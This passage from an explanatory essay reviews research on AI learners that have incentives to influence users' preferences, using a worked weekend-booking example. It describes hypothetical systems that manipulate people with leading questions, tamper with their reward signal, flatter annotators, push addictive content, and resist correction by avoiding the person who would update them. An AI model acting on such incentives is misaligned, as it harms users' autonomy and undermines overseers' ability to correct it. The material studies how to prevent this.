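The details need work. The researchers intend $\delta_{\max}$ to limit the speed of change, but $\Delta(t)$ is the whole gap that has accumulated by step $t$, so the rule caps the size of the gap but still lets it open in a single step. How much of the budget a shift uses also depends heavily on when it happens. A shift of 0.1 uses 10 units if it starts on the first of 100 days and persists, but only 0.1 if it starts on the last day, even if it then persists for years. And because the formula compares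 averages, it can miss large shifts. If an assistant were equally likely to turn Ruth into a devoted fan of cabins or of cities, depending on how an early conversation went, her expected preference might not change.

Kanwal and Tran offer a framework without experiments, and they leave others to choose the distance, the limits and the baseline. Their limits must also rely on estimates of hidden preferences, so the kind of errors seen in the simulation above would affect a limit as much as a penalty.

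### Learning, and people who would have changed anyway

Suppose Ruth has never been hiking. She originally scores a hike 2 and a cabin 6, but after a few hikes she would score a hike 9. If the assistant weights her current and original preferences equally, a hike averages 5.5 and a cabin 6, so the penalized assistant never introduces her to something she would love. The penalty would apply in the same way if she switched plans because she had learned about the building site next to the hotel.

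Carroll and colleagues designed their approach to be conservative, and they accept that they should expect it to penalize some safe policies. The natural baseline reduces the problem, because random suggestions would sometimes include hikes. If these would have raised her score for hiking to 5, hikes average 7 by her current and natural preferences and beat the cabin. Random exposure won't help much with tastes that require instruction, such as a liking for chess or for novels in a foreign language. For education, Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing the system with a good human tutor, so that a student's new interests count as a departure only if the tutor would not have produced them.

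They also handle false beliefs separately, with a rule that the system must not make people's factual errors worse. But their own earlier research found that correcting students' mistaken ideas about learning changed their educational preferences. Such corrections would therefore count toward the system's limit on influence, unless the baseline policy also made them.

Carroll's penalty can also reward a system for holding people still. Suppose Ruth wants cabins now and would come to prefer the city over the next year if left alone. A weekend she wants is worth 10 and any other is worth 0. At the end of the year, the assistant's options score as follows:

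| What the assistant does | By her current preferences | By her initial preferences | By her natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lets her change and books the city | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Lets her change and books the cabin | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Keeps her wanting cabins and books the cabin | 10 | 10 | 0 |

If the initial preferences are the only baseline, keeping her as she was scores 20 and letting her change scores 10, so the assistant gains by working against a change it did not cause. Carroll and colleagues say that they do not want a system that tries to keep people static, and that blindly minimizing the distance from initial preferences would produce one. If the natural baseline is used alone, letting her change scores 20 and keeping her as she was scores 10. With equal weights on all three columns, as in their experiment, the two policies tie at 20. Adding the natural baseline removes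 the reward for keeping her as she was in this case, but it doesn't reward the assistant for letting her change.

Some preferences are worth changing. For someone with a gambling addiction, both of Carroll's baselines could describe a person who still wants to gamble, and the penalty would then discourage a system from helping them stop. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is insufficient where people's existing preferences reflect addiction, discrimination or violence. Designers could add recovery to the list of safe shifts, but they would then have to decide which changes count as improvements, and safe shifts were appealing because they seemed to avoid this decision.

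### What would have happened without the system

Showing users random slates differs from having no recommender. Without one, people would find things through friends, search engines or habit, and would come across some kinds of content far more often than others. Carroll and colleagues claim only that random slates approximate having no recommender and at least remove the influence of a policy that responds to the user.

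The approximation depends on what is in the assistant's catalogue. If nine tenths of the weekends in it are cabins, random suggestions will mostly be cabins, and whatever taste they produce will count as natural. A company could then move the baseline by changing its catalogue. The simulation avoided this problem because its content was evenly spread around the circle. Its users also had to choose something from every slate, whereas many real people would stop using a service that showed them random items. The researchers suggest adding an option to choose nothing.

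Mariano and Frasca's baseline is closer to a world without recommendations because it is the opinion people would reach through their own convictions and each other's influence. But they can calculate it only because the model specifies how people behave without the recommender. A platform that everyone already uses may have no data on that behavior.

For a system that asks questions, the counterpart of random slates would be questions drawn at random from a list. If some of those questions are leading, part of the shift they cause would count as natural. Asking nothing is a cleaner baseline, and developers could estimate it from a randomly chosen group of people who receive no questions. But this would show only how preferences develop on average, and the penalty requires an estimate for each person.

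### Questions that always have some effect

Kanwal and Tran describe asking about preferences as an intervention. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that changing only the wording of a question could shift people's answers even in a simple game, though not in every condition. If every question has some effect on preferences, a rule against any influence would stop a learner from asking anything.

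A graded penalty doesn't have this consequence. Suppose that even the neutral question about weekends converts 5% of the people with the hard preference. Asking then scores 7.15 by the resulting preferences and 6.9 by the original ones. Not asking scores 5 by both, so asking scores higher at any weight. The benefit of asking far outweighs the penalty because the assistant needs the answer to book the right plan. A strict limit could still forbid the question if designers set $\delta_{\max}$ below the effect of an ordinary question.

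People can also limit the influence themselves. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) models users who know that content affects their opinions and so consume less of it. Its analysis and numerical experiments show that such users can prevent or limit unwanted shifts while still getting some value from the platform. Ruth could similarly skip some of the assistant's questions, but its bookings would be worse. This protects only people who notice the influence, and few would suspect a friendly daily question about weekends.

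Small effects are a problem for the penalty too, because it can discourage only the shifts that its estimates detect. If a single question barely moves Ruth's preference, a penalty computed after every question will be mostly estimation error. Computing it over a month would give a clearer signal, but the assistant would receive one penalty for thirty questions, with little indication of which ones changed her mind.

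## Removing the incentive by changing what is learned or optimized

A penalty can outweigh what the learner gains from changing people, but it doesn't remove that gain. Some researchers prefer to remove it, so that nobody has to choose how heavily to weight a penalty. They change what the learner estimates, how far ahead it plans, or when it learns.

### What the person would have said

Armstrong and colleagues explain one such method, counterfactual learning, with an envelope. Suppose a designer tells a learner to maximize the reward function that someone put in an envelope an hour ago. The learner can look for clues about the contents, but it can't change them. If the designer instead tells it to maximize whatever will be in the envelope an hour from now, the learner can write a reward function that is easy to maximize and put it in the envelope. The designer can prevent this by specifying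 the reward function that would have been in the envelope if nobody had switched the learner on. The learner can still put its own note in the envelope, but that note is no evidence of what the envelope would otherwise have contained.

To apply the idea generally, designers choose a fixed default policy $\pi$. In each possible world $\mu$, the target is whatever the original learning process $\rho$ would have produced if the learner had followed that policy:

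$$P(R \mid \eta_\pi, \mu) = \sum_{h} P(h \mid \pi, \mu)\, P(R \mid h, \rho)$$

The sum runs over the complete histories $h$ that the default policy could have led to. The learner doesn't have to follow the default. It infers from its observations which world it is in, and therefore what the default would have led to. Because it can change neither $\pi$ nor the world it started in, the process is uninfluenceable. The benchmark agent in the gridworld experiments worked this way, with a default of walking straight to the mother.

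In the weekend example, suppose the default is to ask Ruth the neutral question. The target is then the preference she would have reported in reply, which is her original preference, so the leading question is now worth 6 to the assistant and the neutral one is worth 7.

The leading question was ahead by 1.5 points when the assistant served the preferences people ended up with. Now it is behind by 1 point, however much people enjoy their cabins. As with slanted wording, this holds only if the assistant accounts for the question's effect on people's answers.

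### What a fixed default costs

The method protects people only if the default is a good one. If the designer made the leading question the default, the target would be what Ruth would have said after hearing it. The process would still be uninfluenceable, because the learner could not alter the target. But asking the leading question would score 8.5, against 7.5 for asking the neutral question or nothing, so the learner would have an incentive to ask it.

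Designers also have to define many things in advance. Armstrong and colleagues point out that if a learning process consists of asking a parent, designers have to define "asking" and "parent" precisely enough for a machine. For Ruth's assistant, they would have to define what counts as a neutral question.

In counterfactual learning, the learner has to estimate an answer that nobody gave. On the first day, the assistant can simply ask the neutral question, but after a year of bookings and conversations, nobody can observe how Ruth would have answered without them. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the learner can still estimate this if it can learn the process that produces people's feedback, and if that process works the same way in the real and imagined worlds. They compare this with direct learning,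 where designers specify how a person's feedback depends on a fixed preference and the learner uses that model to infer the preference. Direct learning is very sensitive to what the designers specify, and the usual response model doesn't describe feedback that the learner has tampered with. With counterfactual learning, the learner gets this relationship from data instead, but that brings back the difficulties of forecasting preference change from logs. Both methods can also need a lot of computation.

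The drawback people would notice most is that the assistant ignores some of their corrections. Suppose the assistant books Ruth a damp cabin, and she tells it never to book another. Under the default, she would not have taken that trip or given that instruction, so the assistant has no reason to obey it. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a counterfactual learner may ignore a real update for this reason. Ruth may have learned something true about cabins, but because she learned it through the assistant's actions, the method treats it like a taste the assistant talked her into.

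Allowing corrections brings the original problem back. Armstrong and colleagues expect that any learning process people can modify while it runs will "almost certainly be riggable", because the learner's behaviour can affect which modifications they make. They suggest looking for processes that are almost unriggable but easier to specify and change. Everitt and colleagues propose keeping the counterfactual target but having the learner plan as if its learning process will never change. The learner then has no reason to resist being changed, and its users can replace the counterfactual target if it causes trouble. This seems the more practical compromise, though it relies on people noticing the trouble.

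### Fixing only the average

The weaker condition, unriggability, requires only that the learner's actions leave the expected reward function unchanged. Armstrong and colleagues use the example of an agent about to play chess to show why this isn't enough. A coin flip decides which side the agent plays. On heads it plays white and earns 1 if white wins, and on tails it plays black and earns 1 if white does not win. Before the flip, the agent can swap the two rewards without swapping the sides.

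If the agent leaves the rewards alone, it has a 50% chance of ending up rewarded for a white win. If it swaps them, the chance is still 50%, so the process is unriggable. But after a swap, the agent earns its reward when its own side loses, and losing on purpose is much easier than winning. Against an equal opponent, it could go from succeeding in about half its games to nearly all of them.

Preferences could be swapped in a similar way. For example, half of an assistant's users might live in the hills and want weekends in the city, while the other half live in the city and want weekends in hill cabins. If short journeys are easier to arrange, an opening conversation that reversed everyone's taste would make every user easier to satisfy, even if it happened before the assistant knew where anyone lived. The same share of people would still want each kind of weekend, so a company that monitored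 only the overall mix of preferences would see no change.

Armstrong and colleagues also give an algebraic recipe for making any riggable process unriggable. For each action, the designer works out how far it moves the expected reward function from its value under the default, then subtracts that movement from whatever the learner ends up with. In the weekend example, consider a mildly leading question that converts 20% of the people who want the city. After it, 60% of people say "cabin" and 40% say "city", so the expected reward function has moved by 0.1 toward the cabin. With the correction, the learner's reward function is

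$$\text{after ``cabin'': } 0.9\,R_{\text{cabin}} + 0.1\,R_{\text{city}} \qquad \text{after ``city'': } 1.1\,R_{\text{city}} - 0.1\,R_{\text{cabin}}$$

These average out to half of each, as they should. But booking the cabin now scores 9 after the first answer, and booking the city scores 4.4 after the second, so the mildly leading question is worth $0.6 \times 9 + 0.4 \times 4.4 = 7.16$, compared with 7 for the neutral question. By people's original preferences, the mildly leading question is worth only 6.6, so the assistant still scores higher by asking a question that serves those preferences worse.

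The correction works against stronger questions. A question that converted half of the people who want the city would now score 6.875, slightly less than a neutral question. The learner gains only from questions that convert fewer than about 43% of them, which are also the questions people are least likely to notice.

### Planning less far ahead

Changing someone often takes time, so a learner that ignores the distant future might have little incentive to do it. A learner's optimization horizon is the number of steps whose rewards it counts. Carroll and colleagues cite Krueger and colleagues (2020) among those who argue for keeping systems myopic, counting only the immediate reward, to avoid incentives for influence. Others have found such incentives in myopic systems, or have proposed longer horizons to remove them. Carroll and colleagues reconcile these views by separating three effects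 of the horizon.

A longer horizon gives the learner more ways to influence people. If changing Ruth's taste takes ten conversations, a learner trained on five-conversation episodes can't learn to do it, but it also can't learn to teach her anything that takes that long.

A longer horizon also gives the gains from influence more time to outweigh the losses. Suppose the assistant could shift Ruth's preference from the city to cabins only by pestering her, which would lose 60 points once. Each of her weekends would then score 10 instead of 4, so the gains would equal the loss after ten weekends and exceed it from the eleventh.

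Carroll and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. The learner adds up each step's reward as the person judges it at the time, and the person can be in only two conditions. One of the learner's actions moves her permanently from her original condition to the other, and nothing happens by chance. If the long-run average reward per step is higher after the change than the best the learner could achieve without it, then every optimal policy changes her once the horizon is long enough, because any initial loss of reward is fixed while the gains keep accumulating. The theorem doesn't specify how long the horizon must be, and real people can change back. Even so, it covers the ordinary situation where someone is slightly easier to please after a change than before it.

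The remaining effect works in the opposite direction, because a longer horizon can include losses that a short one leaves out. In Carroll and colleagues' example, a recommender can show a reader news or clickbait. Clickbait yields more reward at first, but it lowers later rewards by leaving the reader disillusioned with the recommendations. A one-step learner shows clickbait to any reader who still trusts its recommendations, because the loss of trust affects only rewards beyond its horizon. A learner that plans further ahead shows news until the last step, then switches to clickbait because there are no later rewards to lose.

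Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube explored optimizing recommendations over longer horizons, partly to reduce clickbait. They warn that a recommender with a longer horizon might stop using misleading headlines and instead learn to make people addicted, which takes more steps but may yield more reward overall. They present this as hypothetical and say it is uncertain whether real recommenders have learned harmful long-term strategies.

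Designers also can't assume there is one safe cut-off. In another of their constructed examples, doing nothing earns 1 point per step. Influence loses 10 points in each of the first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, eventually falling below zero. Influence earns more in total than doing nothing for horizons of 6 to 15 steps, and less for all others. A company that tested horizons of 5 and 20 would find no problem at either, and might deploy the system with a horizon of 10.

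Shortening the horizon has another drawback for a system that asks questions. In this example, the assistant receives the points from either question, including the extra points from the leading one, at the next booking. If the horizon stops before the booking, the assistant has no reason to lead Ruth, but it also has no reason to ask her anything. Extending the horizon to include the booking restores both reasons, so no horizon makes the assistant ask the neutral question and avoid the leading one.

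A myopic learner may also maintain a preference change that it would not have started. A one-step learner would not show the original Bob a conspiracy video, because doing so immediately scores −100. If Bob had already become a conspiracy theorist for some other reason, the same learner would show him the videos indefinitely.

### Learning first and acting later

Armstrong and colleagues' theory concerns learners that work out their goal while pursuing it. Developers more often separate learning the goal from pursuing it, as in RLHF, and freeze the reward model before they train a system to score well on it. If people wrote the questions in advance, the system cannot influence the answers, and changing Ruth's mind later will not change the frozen model.

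However, the protection depends on what the model has learned to reward. If people rated whole conversations after they ended, the model may have learned that a leading question tends to be followed by a satisfied customer. It would give the leading question 8.5 and the neutral one 7, and freezing it would preserve the incentive. Carroll and colleagues see a similar problem in standard RLHF, where annotators judge responses after reading them. A response can get a better rating because it persuaded the annotator, for instance by flattering them, sounding authoritative or leaving something out.

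A frozen model also becomes outdated, and optimizing it can lead to reward lock-in, the entrenchment of the preferences people had when the system learned them, so developers will want to retrain it. Carroll and colleagues doubt that retraining is always enough, because by then people may report whatever preferences the system has encouraged. Each version of the system could affect the next round of answers even if it was trained without any incentive to do so.

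Everitt and colleagues describe an alternative for systems that keep learning, in which the learner judges all future outcomes by its current reward function. If the learner takes into account that a new reward function would change its later behaviour, it may try to prevent the update, for instance by avoiding the person who would correct it. If it plans as though no update will come, it has no reason to prevent or cause one.

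Farquhar and colleagues (2022) proposed path-specific objectives, which credit an action only for effects that don't pass through a protected part of the world, such as the person's preferences. In the weekend example, the assistant would get credit for booking the right plan but none for making Ruth easier to please.

### Shifts that earn the learner nothing

All of these designs aim to make the learner indifferent to changing people, so it could still change them by accident. Everitt and colleagues leave such side effects to future work, while Carroll and colleagues deliberately define incentives for influence broadly enough to include them. On their definition, an objective creates such an incentive if every optimal policy makes the person's preferences develop differently from how they would have if the system had done nothing, whether or not the change helps the system. They give the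 example of a system rewarded only for acting at random, which would gain nothing from changing anyone's preferences but might change them anyway through its random actions.

Designers who settle for indifference assume that accidental shifts will usually be milder than shifts a system has an incentive to cause. According to Carroll and colleagues, Farquhar and colleagues formalized this assumption as a condition called stability, and their own simulated recommender suggested that many real settings don't meet it. The assumption seems plausible for a system that affects people in many small, unrelated ways, but it is weaker where the most useful action also happens to change people.

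In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate it if he became one. A system that serves only his original preferences will keep encouraging him to write, even though each further step scores −10 by his new preferences. The system is rewarded for the poetry, not for changing what he wants, but becoming a poet changes what he wants. The clickbait recommender behaves similarly if its designers score it by the reader's initial preferences. It shows clickbait at every step, because its score still reflects the reader's initial high opinion of clickbait even after the reader becomes disillusioned.

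Questions can have the same problem. Everitt and colleagues note that a counterfactual learner still has a reason to seek information, and might even forcefully interrogate someone to get it. The weekend example can be adapted to show a milder version. Suppose people answer a plain question in line with their original preferences 80% of the time. A vivid question, which asks them to imagine each weekend in detail, raises this to 90%. But the images stay with people after they answer, and half of those who wanted the city come to want cabins.

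| | Plain question | Vivid question |
|---|---|---|
| Average score by the original preferences | 5.6 | 6.3 |
| People whose booking doesn't match their original preference | 20% | 10% |
| People whose booking doesn't match their resulting preference | 20% | 30% |

A counterfactual learner whose target is the original preference will ask the vivid question because it measures that preference more accurately. The learner gains nothing from changing users' preferences and would ask the same question if none changed. But the question changes what a quarter of its users want, and most of them are going to the city when they would now rather have a cabin. To stop the learner from choosing the vivid question, designers would have to penalize or limit the shift itself, which requires estimating the shift after all.
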